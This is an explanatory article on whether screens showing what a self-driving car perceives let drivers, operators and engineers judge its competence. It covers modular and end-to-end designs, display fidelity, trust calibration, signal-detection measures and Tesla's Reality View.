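# Judging an automated system's competence from displays of what it perceives

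## How an automated system represents its surroundings and what a screen can show

Many cars, drones and other automated machines have a display that shows what the machine's software has detected nearby and what it will do next. Designers call showing people this information transparency. Its purpose is partly to help people decide how far to rely on the machine, which works only if the display is good evidence of reliability. Researchers have studied this question mostly in automated driving, and less in aviation, the control of uncrewed vehicles and medicine.

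A typical case is a driver in a car that steers and brakes by itself but needs supervision. On a narrow street, the screen shows a small figure on a bicycle ahead and to the right, and the driver sees a real cyclist in that spot through the windscreen, riding towards a parked van. The driver concludes from this one correctly placed drawing that the car will handle the cyclist, and leaves the wheel alone. This is a conclusion about the car's competence, meaning how reliably it does its task across the conditions in which people use it.

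### From sensors to steering

The older way to build a self-driving car, which engineers call a modular design, is as a chain of separate programs that each pass their result to the next. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) list the stages as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, plus a program that locates the car by comparing sensor readings with a stored map. The table follows the cyclist through the chain, using illustrative numbers for a car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h).

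| Step | What the step produces | The cyclist at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Images, distances and speeds, not yet divided into things | A patch of pixels and perhaps a cluster of laser returns |
| Perception | A list of objects with type, position and speed; the area where the car can drive | "Cyclist, 36 m ahead, 1 m from the kerb, 5 m/s" |
| Prediction | Likely paths of each moving object over the next several seconds | Probably swings out around the van; may stop behind it |
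| Planning | The car's own path and speed | Slow to 5 m/s and stay behind until the van is past |
| Control | Commands to steering, throttle and brakes | Brake at 2 m/s² for about four and a half seconds |

As Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, lidar and radar send out laser light and radio waves and pick up the reflections. This lets them measure distance directly. Cameras only collect existing light, so a car with cameras alone has to estimate a cyclist's distance from images. The cyclist on the screen may look equally definite whether the car uses cameras alone or measures distance with lidar or radar.

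The system's internal representation is all the information it computes and holds about its surroundings. Its world model is the part of that representation that covers how the surroundings are arranged and how they will change. In a modular car, the world model consists mainly of the object list and the predicted paths. The planner chooses the car's own path and speed.

A system can describe a street as a list of objects, or it can divide the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimate which of them contain something. *AGO* (2025) describes a version in which each cube also carries a label such as "road" or "vehicle". A system can also estimate which cubes will be full a few seconds from now. Labels from a fixed set of classes can make a system less robust to unusual objects, according to *DIO* (2025), so some methods estimate only whether space is full. Grids that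 cover both space and time also take a lot of memory, which keeps them coarse. In an unlabelled grid, a cyclist is a moving clump of full cubes, so a screen that draws a bicycle must get the label from somewhere else.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular car, the planner receives a list of detected objects that a person could also read. If a cyclist is missing from the list, the planner will choose a path as though the cyclist were not there, and an engineer can find the omission in the log afterwards. Displaying the list on a screen takes little more than graphics software.

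However, the planner receives only the information that the list has fields for. If a cyclist glances over one shoulder before pulling out, a list with fields only for type, position and speed cannot record the glance. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) count this among the main weaknesses of modular designs, in which planners may work from simplified or delayed descriptions that discard information the sensors had picked up.

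One remedy is to keep the separate objects but let training determine how to describe each one, using a vector (a list of numbers) instead of fields that a programmer chose. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a pedestrian's vector might encode the position of the head, arms and legs, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, probably uses something similar in its current cars. A screen can still show where each object is, but it cannot display the vector in a form that a driver would understand.

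An end-to-end system goes further. One trained network runs from sensor data to actions, with no hand-written step between perceiving and planning. Usage of the term varies. Guan and colleagues note that in its narrowest sense it covers only networks that turn camera images straight into steering, while many recent systems under the same name keep object descriptions or occupancy grids inside them and train everything together towards good driving. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives an example of the narrow kind, a method that maps an image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action. (Such a command might be "turn left".)

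A network of that narrow kind has no list of objects to draw, but its many internal numbers may well contain information about the cyclist. Researchers call information decodable if someone can read it out of those numbers, whether or not the network uses it. To show a cyclist on the screen, engineers have to train an extra piece of network to turn the internal numbers into objects, using examples for which they already know the right answer. The steering commands need not pass through this extra piece, because they can be computed separately from the same internal numbers.

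Several published designs have this structure. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Waymo research model that produces planned paths, detected objects and road elements as different outputs from the same camera data. The model in *OccVLA* (2025) learns to predict occupancy during training. Engineers can decode that occupancy into a readable form, but the model can skip that step when it drives. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), Tesla's head of AI, says that the company's network no longer explicitly perceives vehicles or road boundaries. He says engineers can prompt it for objects, traffic lights or an explanation in words, but only the control actions matter in the car, and the rest is "auxiliary". Auxiliary outputs can still improve the driving, because training the network to produce them also changes the shared trunk. In *Building Foundational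 Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) compares them to reasoning traces, which help to produce the right action and which engineers can search when the action was wrong.

Some systems use both kinds of representation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned vectors and also produce explicit objects and road elements. The company says the explicit form makes it possible to check the system's output for safety while the car is driving, and a separate onboard program verifies each path the learned model proposes. *MoST* (2024), an earlier Waymo paper, supports keeping some explicit structure on the grounds that the intermediate representations of fully end-to-end systems are far harder to validate and inspect.

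So the labels "modular" and "end-to-end" are poor guides to how much a driver can learn from a screen. The driver watching the cyclist needs to know whether the car also uses the data behind the drawing to choose its path, and cars with the same label can differ on that.

### What displays show

A display here means anything that presents an internal representation to a person, whether a screen, an overlay on the windscreen or a spoken sentence. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) sorted displays by whether they show detection, prediction or planning, and built one of each. The detection display tinted pedestrians and cyclists red, other vehicles blue and signs yellow on a video of a real street. The prediction display put a circle over each person, dark blue for someone about to cross, light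 blue for someone staying on the pavement and yellow where the prediction was uncertain. Arrows showed where vehicles, including the car itself, would go. Neural networks supplied the tints and circles, but the researchers added the arrows by hand in video-editing software, so the arrows were not the output of any driving system.

A driver can feel as well as see a car's planned path. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a Tesla waiting to join a main road. The steering wheel begins to turn, the start of the path appears on the screen, and the car creeps forward. The whole path then shows in blue as the car pulls out.

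Some displays show the system's confidence, which may not correspond to anything visible in the street. Colley and colleagues coloured their arrows from blue to pink as the prediction became less certain. They also review earlier designs that used a row of bars to show how well the automation could operate, or a simple face-like symbol that appeared when it reached its limits. The remaining displays use words. A car might explain that it is braking gently for a pedestrian, although Nebot and Berrio Perez think a good deal of research is still needed on how to convey such explanations well. A voice in the car doesn't necessarily come from the driving software. For example, the assistant that Waymo (2026) offers its passengers has no access to real-time driving data.

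A display can also mislead by leaving things out. Colley and colleagues drew every relevant road user because they assumed that people would think the system had not detected anything missing from the display. Commercial designers often prefer a cleaner picture. Google Design, writing about Waymo's passenger screens, says that riders probably do not want to see everything the car detects and get "tidy visuals" instead. A rider who assumes that the screen shows everything detected will wrongly conclude that the software missed some objects.

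### Who reads them

The driver has the least time. In the example, the car is 36 metres from the cyclist and closing at 9 metres per second, so without braking it would reach the cyclist in four seconds. Any glance at the screen uses some of that time. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the driver's job as watching the road, understanding what the car is doing and being ready to take over instantly. Most drivers know how their own car has behaved on past trips but little about how it works. A safety driver, employed by a company to sit in a car during testing, has the same few seconds but more training, and may know which faults the current software tends to have.

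Passengers in a driverless taxi can study its screens for as long as they like, but they can do little with what they learn beyond asking the car to pull over or deciding not to book another ride. The screens reflect this limited role. The trade publication Just Auto reports that Waymo designed its newest screens for a "lean-back" ride, with journey information alongside music and cabin controls.

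Remote operators see more. Waymo (2024) gives its staff live video from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, and lets them rewind the feeds, so they can compare the picture with the street. However, they do not follow a car along its route. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they respond only when a car sends a request, and about 70 are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

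Other companies described similar arrangements in early 2026, when US Senator Edward Markey asked them about remote staff. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the trucking company's specialists can only advise, and that a truck must stay safe even if nobody answers. Zoox says its staff can see what the system sees and hears and which actions it intends to take. Motional says its car sends a proposed plan with its request, and that the person who approves it has had about 60 days of training. Tesla says its staff can take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Most of these remote staff therefore judge a single proposal at a difficult moment, often with the car already stopped, and see little of the routine driving in between.

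Engineers, by contrast, have hours or days to study recorded data, and they often know the right answer. If they know which objects were in a scene, they can check whether the perception module found them all, as Understanding AI points out. They can also take a clip in which an old version of the software passed too close to a pedestrian and run the new version on it, as Elluswamy describes in both talks. Waymo (2020) printed a picture closer to the engineer's view than to the passenger's. It shows an intersection with vehicles in green and purple boxes, pedestrians in yellow and cyclists in red. A driver could look at the same boxes but would not have the recording, the right answers or data from many other intersections.

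### The inference from picture to competence

The driver who relaxed on seeing the cyclist on the screen was relying on an argument, though probably without putting it into words. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The screen shows what the system represents.
2. The system acts on what it represents.
3. An accurate picture goes with safe behaviour.
4. People can read the picture and adjust their reliance on the system accordingly.

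So people can judge the system's competence from the screen.

A driver who takes over because the cyclist is missing from the screen relies on the same premises, but treats a bad picture as a sign of bad driving. The argument needs all four premises, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each held in nine out of ten cases in which the earlier ones held, all four would hold in about two cases out of three. If a premise failed, the picture would be poor evidence about the driving, though this would not show that the car drives badly. The driver would then need some other reason to rely on the car.

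The screen must reflect the car's own representation of its surroundings because the driver sees only the screen, not the software. If other software drew the figure of the cyclist, or a designer's rule removed it to keep the screen tidy, the driver would be learning about the graphics rather than about what the car perceives.

A drawing can accurately show what the system represents, but it has a bearing on what the car does only if the system also acts on that representation. The network might represent a cyclist's position, and an extra branch of the network might draw it correctly, while the steering depends on something else, such as the lane markings or the car in front.

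Even a planner that uses the cyclist's exact position can plot a path 30 centimetres from the handlebars. Inferring competence from the display therefore depends on the premise that accurate perception goes with safe behaviour. Competence also concerns the whole range of conditions in which people use the car, and the driver has seen only one cyclist on one street. The accuracy of this picture must therefore also indicate safe behaviour in other conditions, such as at the next junction or in the rain.

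The last premise concerns the driver. Even a perfectly informative screen doesn't help a driver who has no time to look at it, doesn't notice that a cyclist is missing from it, or notices but doesn't take the wheel. Drivers also need to rely on the system more when it deserves more reliance and less when it deserves less. A display that made every driver more confident, whatever the car could do, would fail this requirement even if everything on it were correct.

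## What counts as judging competence correctly

The driver in the example left the wheel alone after seeing the cyclist on the screen. Passing the cyclist safely wouldn't show that the driver judged the car well, because even a bad car can sometimes do that. A driver who takes over just before a bad car fails hasn't necessarily judged it well either, since some drivers take over from every car. A useful definition of good judgement has to cover many situations, including some in which the system would have failed.

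### Competence, trust and reliance

Reliability is the share of cases of one kind that a system handles properly. A self-driving car might safely pass 999 of every 1,000 cyclists in dry weather and 980 in heavy rain. A judgement of its competence has to take account of both figures, and of how the car handles junctions, roadworks and every other situation people use it in.

Trust and reliance describe the person. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the car steer. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust a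 machine but have no time to switch it on, and a tired driver may leave the car in control despite doubting it.

Lee and See use two terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley for reliance that doesn't suit the machine. Misuse means relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse means rejecting automation that could do the job. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused an automated navigation system when they failed to step in after it malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

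Lee and See trace both problems partly to trust that doesn't match what the system can do. They call trust calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them, and distrust when it falls short. They separately define resolution as how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes.

Suppose that three cars handle 55%, 75% and 95% of difficult situations properly, and that a driver's trust in each car is their estimate of its percentage. A driver who estimates 73%, 75% and 77% is right on average but has poor resolution, since a 40-point range in capability produces only a 4-point range in trust. This driver overtrusts the worst car by 18 points and distrusts the best by the same amount. Another driver, who estimates 45%, 65% and 85%, distrusts every car by ten points but judges the differences between them exactly. The second driver's error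 is easier to correct, because telling them that all the cars are a bit better than they think would fix it.

Trust can also vary in specificity. With high functional specificity, a driver might trust the car to keep its lane but not to pass cyclists. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust would fall as soon as rain blurred the cameras and recover when the rain stopped. A driver whose trust is low in both kinds of specificity has one level of trust for the whole car and changes it slowly.

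### Judging the system and judging the moment

Specificity matters because people use displays to make both a global judgment, about whether the system is good, and a local one, about whether it will fail in the current situation. A driver who knows that a car fails in 5% of difficult situations can make the global judgment, but still can't tell whether the car will fail with the cyclist ahead.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the difference with a program that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals which kinds of case the program tends to get right, people can sensibly trust it on those cases, even though its average performance hasn't changed. The paper concludes that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct cases from its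 incorrect ones. By the same reasoning, a car that fails in 5% of situations, all of them in heavy rain, may be easier to supervise than a car that fails in 2% with no visible pattern.

Which judgement matters more depends on what the person can do. A passenger choosing whether to book a driverless taxi accepts or rejects the system as a whole, and so needs a global judgement. A driver supervising a car has to decide at each moment whether to step in, and so does a remote operator looking at a single proposed path.

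Experience is a slow way to reach the global judgement. If failures are independent, a car that mishandles one cyclist in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 100 in a row without trouble, and a car that mishandles one in 100 still has about a 37% chance. Watching 100 uneventful passes therefore gives a driver only modest evidence about which car it is. This is part of the appeal of a screen that seems to show the car's abilities directly.

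### Telling failures from the rest

The local judgement is easier to score, because researchers can compare what a supervisor did with what the system would have done. In an invented example of 1,000 situations, the system would fail in 50. Without a display, the supervisor intervenes in 40% of those 50 and in 10% of the other 950. Display A makes the supervisor warier in general, while Display B helps the supervisor see which situations are dangerous.

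| | Failures caught, of 50 | Failures missed | Needless interventions, of 950 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 20 (40%) | 30 | 95 (10%) | 1.03 |
| Display A | 30 (60%) | 20 | 209 (22%) | 1.03 |
| Display B | 30 (60%) | 20 | 95 (10%) | 1.53 |

Both displays raise the number of failures caught from 20 to 30, so an evaluation that tested people only on failures would rate them as equal. The last column shows how they differ, using d-prime (d′), a measure from signal detection theory, which is a way of analysing how people tell one kind of event from another.

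The theory assumes that each situation gives the supervisor an impression of danger, which varies in strength but is stronger on average when the system is about to fail. The strengths of these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for safe situations and one for failures, with the failure curve centred on a higher value. The supervisor intervenes whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies the model to people aided by automation, explains that d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the supervisor can do no better than guess.

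Researchers calculate it from two proportions:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of failures in which the supervisor intervenes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe situations in which the supervisor intervenes. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Without a display, d′ is z(0.40) − z(0.10), or −0.25 + 1.28, which is 1.03. For display B it is z(0.60) − z(0.10), or 0.25 + 1.28, which is 1.53. For display A it is z(0.60) − z(0.22), which is also about 1.03. Display B has moved the two curves further apart, whereas display A has only moved the threshold closer to the safe curve.

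Display A could still be worth having. With it, the supervisor catches ten more failures but intervenes needlessly 114 more times, which is worthwhile if missing a failure is more than about 11 times as bad as intervening needlessly. That is probably true when the failure is a collision with a cyclist. But the designers could have achieved the same result by telling the supervisor to be more careful, without showing anything about what the system perceives. Display B is better than no display however the two errors are weighted, and it is the only one that has improved the supervisor's judgement of when the system will fail.

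Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar separation for people who receive advice from an AI system. They compare each person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. Part of the person's shortfall comes from following the system too often or too rarely overall. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. They measure both kinds of error by how much worse they make the outcome, since an error matters little if the person's own decision would have been about as good as the system's. By this standard, the table is simplified, because it counts every intervention in a failure as a success, even though taking the wheel helps only if the driver then does better than the car.

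Guo and colleagues also object to the common practice of calling reliance appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A person can sensibly follow a system that is usually right and still accept a wrong answer, because nothing available could have revealed the error. Counting this as misuse blames the person for lacking information. Measuring how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones across many cases is still useful for comparing displays, because a good display is supposed to supply some of the missing information.

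Experiments with advice often define these terms the other way round. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026) and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a hit is accepting correct advice, and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice, which in the table is a missed failure. The value of d′ is the same under either convention, but a high hit rate in an advice study may only mean that people accepted nearly all the advice.

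Failures are rare, which makes the hit rate hard to measure precisely. With 50 failures and a true hit rate of 40%, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about seven percentage points. With five failures, the rate would typically move by more than 20 points. If a supervisor catches every failure in a small test, z has no finite value, and researchers have to adjust the rate slightly, as *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) describes. Most experiments therefore use systems that fail far more often than a car on sale would. The advice was wrong a quarter of the time in the uncrewed vehicle experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. People may be less watchful when failures are much rarer than that.

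Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to the human oversight that laws now call for. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that supervisors can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on them, and override or stop them (European Commission, *Article 14*). It does not set a hit rate. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-approval law.

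### Why more trust is not better judgement

In the example, the supervisor leaves the system alone in 885 of the 1,000 situations without a display, in 761 with display A and in 875 with display B. Display B, the one that improves judgement, barely changes how much the supervisor relies on the system overall, so a questionnaire about general trust might show no effect.

An attractive, reassuring display C might lead the supervisor to intervene in only 20% of failures and 3% of other situations. Trust would presumably rise. The supervisor would catch 10 failures instead of 20, and d′ would stay at about 1.04. Yet the share of all decisions that were correct would rise from 87.5% to about 93%, because most situations are safe and the supervisor would intervene needlessly in fewer of them. A supervisor who never intervened would score 95%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure when failures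 are rare. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 16 of which reported overall accuracy, usually alongside other measures.

Trusting people are not necessarily careless, either. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, though they say the idea needs more research.

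### How researchers measure it

In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to bring people's trust into line with a system's capabilities. They excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can tell whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how good the system is. Much of the medical research they found had this problem because it aimed only to raise trust. All the studies they kept took place online or in laboratories.

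Researchers usually measure trust as an attitude with questionnaires. Sixteen of the 96 papers used the same established scale, while some researchers used a single question of their own. Questionnaires suit the global judgement, but a driver can't fill one in while approaching a cyclist. People may also not make the distinctions that the questions assume. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK 15 outputs each from a program that classifies skin lesions. Participants rated their trust in each output, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, and they struggled to tell the three apart. Telling people about the program's limitations reliably affected calibration in these case-by-case ratings, but not in the questionnaire about the system as a whole.

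Takeovers are closer to what matters for safety. UW-Madison's *What were they thinking?* describes a 2026 driving-simulator study by Zhang, Mehta and McDonald, in which drivers who chose to take control also reported lower trust. But a takeover count alone can't distinguish display A from display B, because it doesn't separate necessary takeovers from needless ones. On a real road, researchers often can't separate them either, because once the driver intervenes, no one can see what the car would have done. A simulator or recorded data can show this, provided that the simulated car fails as the real one would.

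The same researchers recorded where drivers looked and measured their brain activity. Drivers who took over looked more at the control for switching off the automation, and four regions of their brains were less active. These measurements are continuous, unlike a questionnaire, and don't interrupt the driving. But the researchers could not use them to predict what a driver would do. Gaze is also ambiguous, because someone may watch the road closely out of distrust or out of good habit, and may look straight at the screen without noticing that a cyclist is missing from it.

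Another approach is to ask people to predict what the system will do next. Jacovi and Miller recommend this as a partial measure, since the purpose of trust is to anticipate how a system will behave. It tests understanding more directly than a trust rating does. Still, a driver might correctly predict that the car will pass the cyclist at 50 km/h without realising that this leaves too little room, so the test should also ask whether the predicted action is safe. The test has to include enough failures too, because if the car carries on normally in 950 situations out of 1,000, a person who always predicts that it will do so scores 95%.

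Studies of advice can be more precise. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people first made their own decision, then saw the system's advice and could change their minds. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice. Counting only agreements or switches leaves out whether the advice was correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the person and the system agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. The method also doesn't fit driving well, because a driver supervising a car never records a first decision. For studies without first decisions, *Beyond AI advice* suggests comparing people who received advice with a group who didn't.

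Even with good data on trust and on the system, researchers have to decide how to compare them. Most of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed checked whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. If people did, they noticed a difference, but they might still have overtrusted both systems. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability across several levels, which comes closer to measuring resolution, but trust can correlate highly with reliability and still be too high or too low throughout. A smaller group compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand some of them to an automated aid. From the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, the researchers could work out that handing over 18 images was too many and 10 too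 few. Even then, participants who handed over too many may have done so because they wanted less work, not because they trusted the aid too much.

All these comparisons require someone to know what the right answer was. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust in areas where nobody knows the right answer. Their example is a hiker who follows an AI system's correct advice about the shortest path, finds no shelter there from a storm, and slips on the wet ground. The advice was trustworthy, but nothing in the exchange raised the question of whether the hiker should want the shortest path. They accept that calibration works for well-defined problems. Whether a car would have hit a cyclist is such a problem, at least in a simulator, but the right answer is less clear when judging whether the car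 gave the cyclist a considerate amount of room.

They also point out that deciding whether to trust a system is only one way of coping with uncertainty. People can instead follow a rule they chose in advance, for example. A driver who always steers manually past cyclists doesn't need to judge the car's competence with cyclists at all.

### The right amount of trust for the wrong reason

Suppose a car handles 95% of difficult situations properly and its driver believes exactly that, but only because the graphics on the screen look expensive. The driver's trust is perfectly calibrated, but it seems wrong to say the driver has judged the car well.

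Jacovi and Miller consider almost the same case, a user who trusts an AI model because of its polished interface. Polish and quality may go together, since a company with a large budget can pay for both, but the polish doesn't make the model better. They call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring a person's trust, changing how well the system really works, and measuring the trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. If a software update cut the car's success rate to 80% and left the graphics alone, the driver who admired them would still believe it was 95%. By this definition the driver's trust was unwarranted even before the update, when it was accurate.

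In Lee and See's terms, the driver's trust was calibrated at one level of capability but had no resolution. This is a good reason to vary a system's reliability in an experiment, since accurate trust at a single level might be a coincidence.

A harder version of the case is a driver who trusts the car when the figures on the screen move smoothly, naively believing that smooth drawing takes a powerful computer and that a powerful computer drives well. Suppose the figures jitter whenever the car's estimates of where things are become uncertain, and that this is also when it tends to drive badly. The driver's trust then falls at the right moments. It passes the test, because making the car worse at locating objects would make the figures jitter and the driver more cautious. On the supervisor's scorecard, this driver might do better than someone who understands the software correctly but never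 looks at the screen.

On a given day, safety depends more on whether the driver catches the system's mistakes than on whether the driver's theory of the display is right, but the theory matters when something changes. If the manufacturer smooths the animation to make it more pleasant to watch, the jitter disappears while the uncertainty remains, and the driver has no reason to suspect that a useful warning is gone. A driver who understood why the jitter mattered would at least know what to ask about after the update.

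## Whether the screen shows what the system represents

Smoothing the animation can lower display fidelity, the degree to which a display matches the system's internal representation.

A display has high fidelity if it shows what the system represents, even when the system is wrong about the street. Suppose a car's software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and the screen draws a pedestrian there. A driver who looks up and sees nobody can tell that the software has made a mistake. If the graphics software deleted the figure as implausible, the picture would be more accurate, but the driver would lose this evidence of the mistake.

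A car's screen can leave out something that the system represents, or show something that the system doesn't represent. An omission makes the car look less capable than it is, so the driver may take over needlessly. An addition is usually worse, because the driver may rely on the car to avoid a cyclist that its software hasn't detected.

Some detected objects are missing from the screen because the graphics software has a limited library of shapes. If the library has no horse, the software has to leave out a detected horse or draw it as something else. Designers also filter out uncertain detections. A car might slow down for a shape that has a 40% chance of being a cyclist, while its screen shows only objects identified with at least 70% confidence.

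Smoothing can cause both failures. To stop objects from blinking on and off, the software might draw an object only after detecting it in several consecutive frames, and keep drawing it for half a second after losing it. A newly detected cyclist is then briefly missing from the screen, and one the software has lost briefly stays on it. Delay makes the whole picture show where things were, not where the software now places them. A newer problem arises when a neural network generates the entire image. It must fill every part, and where it has little information, it adds whatever usually appears in such a place.

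### Tesla's object graphics

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver watches the road. For years its screen showed ready-made 3D models of vehicles, people and road markings on a plain background. Cristovao (2022) catalogued these models in *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean* and noted that they didn't correspond one-to-one with what the car could detect and use, though Tesla kept the two close.

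At that time the car could detect emergency vehicles, but the screen didn't draw them. The screen drew every traffic light with three lamps, however many the real one had. An orange cone on the screen could stand for a cone, a construction barrel or sometimes a mailbox. A stop line might appear at a junction that had none on the road. This wasn't necessarily an addition in the sense used here, because the car may have worked out where to stop and represented that place. Tesla had also begun to draw a pile of debris for any object that the software had detected but couldn't identify. The pile matched the software's representation, an object of unknown type, even though it didn't look like the actual object.

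Cristovao lists seven types of vehicle in the library, from motorcycles to buses, but no trains. Drivers waiting at railway crossings saw passing trains displayed as lines of lorries. Futurism (2025) describes a January 2025 video in which a train appeared first as lorries and then as a string of enormously long cars, which grew, flickered and sometimes moved off the track.

Futurism treated this mainly as a failure of recognition, but allowed that missing graphics might be the cause. The perception software might have classified the train correctly, and the graphics software might then have drawn the nearest model it had. Or the perception software might have had no class for trains, and "lorry" was the best label available. In that case the screen showed the system's representation correctly, and the error was in perception. The stretched cars fit either explanation. By 2022, according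 to Cristovao, Tesla was scaling each model to the dimensions the software had calculated, so a car as long as a railway wagon may mean that the software measured the wagon about right and the screen showed the wrong shape.

A driver at the crossing can't tell which of these explanations is right, although an engineer could look up the label in the log. The label may hardly matter for the decision to wait, because a long solid object is crossing the road either way. It could matter for predicting what happens next, though, since a line of lorries may stop and leave a gap, while wagons stay coupled.

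Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Vision renders cargo train bogies as semi-trucks on the center display* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed that the lorries needed fixing. Another user suggested a programming rule that would draw any lorry-like object on a railway track as part of a train, and Musk called this a "fair point". The rule would make the picture more accurate, but if the perception system had no class for trains, the rule would also hide a real misclassification and lead drivers to believe that the car recognised trains.

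### Readable outputs from an end-to-end network

The older graphics became weaker evidence once Tesla adopted an end-to-end network. If the screen drew its cars from the auxiliary outputs that Elluswamy described in the October 2025 talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, the driving didn't have to depend on those outputs.

Elluswamy's reasons for the change also involve information that object graphics leave out. In one clip, the car waits until the last of several chickens has crossed the road. In another, the car reverses and drives round some geese that are standing still. A screen that used the same model of a bird for both flocks would not show this difference, and a modular planner's object list can omit it too.

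The talk also covered a richer output based on Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged 3D blobs and can redraw it from other viewpoints. The usual version can take tens of minutes per scene. Tesla's takes about 220 milliseconds and can train jointly with the driving network, according to a post by Elluswamy translated in Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). Engineers can use the result to check whether the car is keeping clear of an obstacle. According to the post, a small model that reasons in words was also already running in FSD version 14. Elluswamy presented these outputs as ways to debug and interpret the network, not as a new screen for drivers.

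### How Reality View makes its picture

On 21 November 2026, Tesla began sending FSD version 15 to early-access customers. Its new display, Reality View, looks like video from a drone following the car and includes the actual buildings, trees and kerbs on the street. Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla says it replaced "explicit model signals" with one end-to-end visualization that needs less computing power in total.

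Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's ‘Reality View’ has one complaint* (2026) summarises posts on X in which Musk explained the mechanism. A network called the Universal Vision Encoder turns the camera images into features, which are lists of numbers that describe what the images contain. A second network, with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), uses these features to produce the driving actions. A third, with about 1 billion, uses the same features to produce the picture. This third network is a much smaller version of a model that Tesla uses to generate artificial driving scenes as training data.

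The picture network is a diffusion model, which means that it has learned to turn random noise into images. To make a new picture, it takes the previous one, adds noise, and then removes the noise with the encoder's features as a guide. In the simplest form of the method, the starting point is

x = (1 − s) × previous picture + s × noise

where s is between 0 and 1. If s is close to 0, most of the previous picture survives, so the video is steady but slow to change. If s is close to 1, the network builds each picture almost from nothing, so it can respond faster, but surfaces may shimmer. The published accounts give no value for s. Unless it is 1, part of what the driver sees comes from earlier pictures.

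The network makes eight images at a time for playback at 36 per second, so each batch lasts about 0.22 seconds. It spreads the work over four cycles. If these are cycles of the encoder, which runs 18 times a second, a batch also takes about 0.22 seconds to make. The network would then just keep up with playback, but the features it started from would be about 0.22 seconds old when the batch was ready.

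Teslarati puts the total lag at a fraction of a second, and TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update* puts it at around one second. In the earlier example, the car approaches the cyclist at 9 metres per second, so with a one-second lag the cyclist would be 27 metres away when the screen showed 36.

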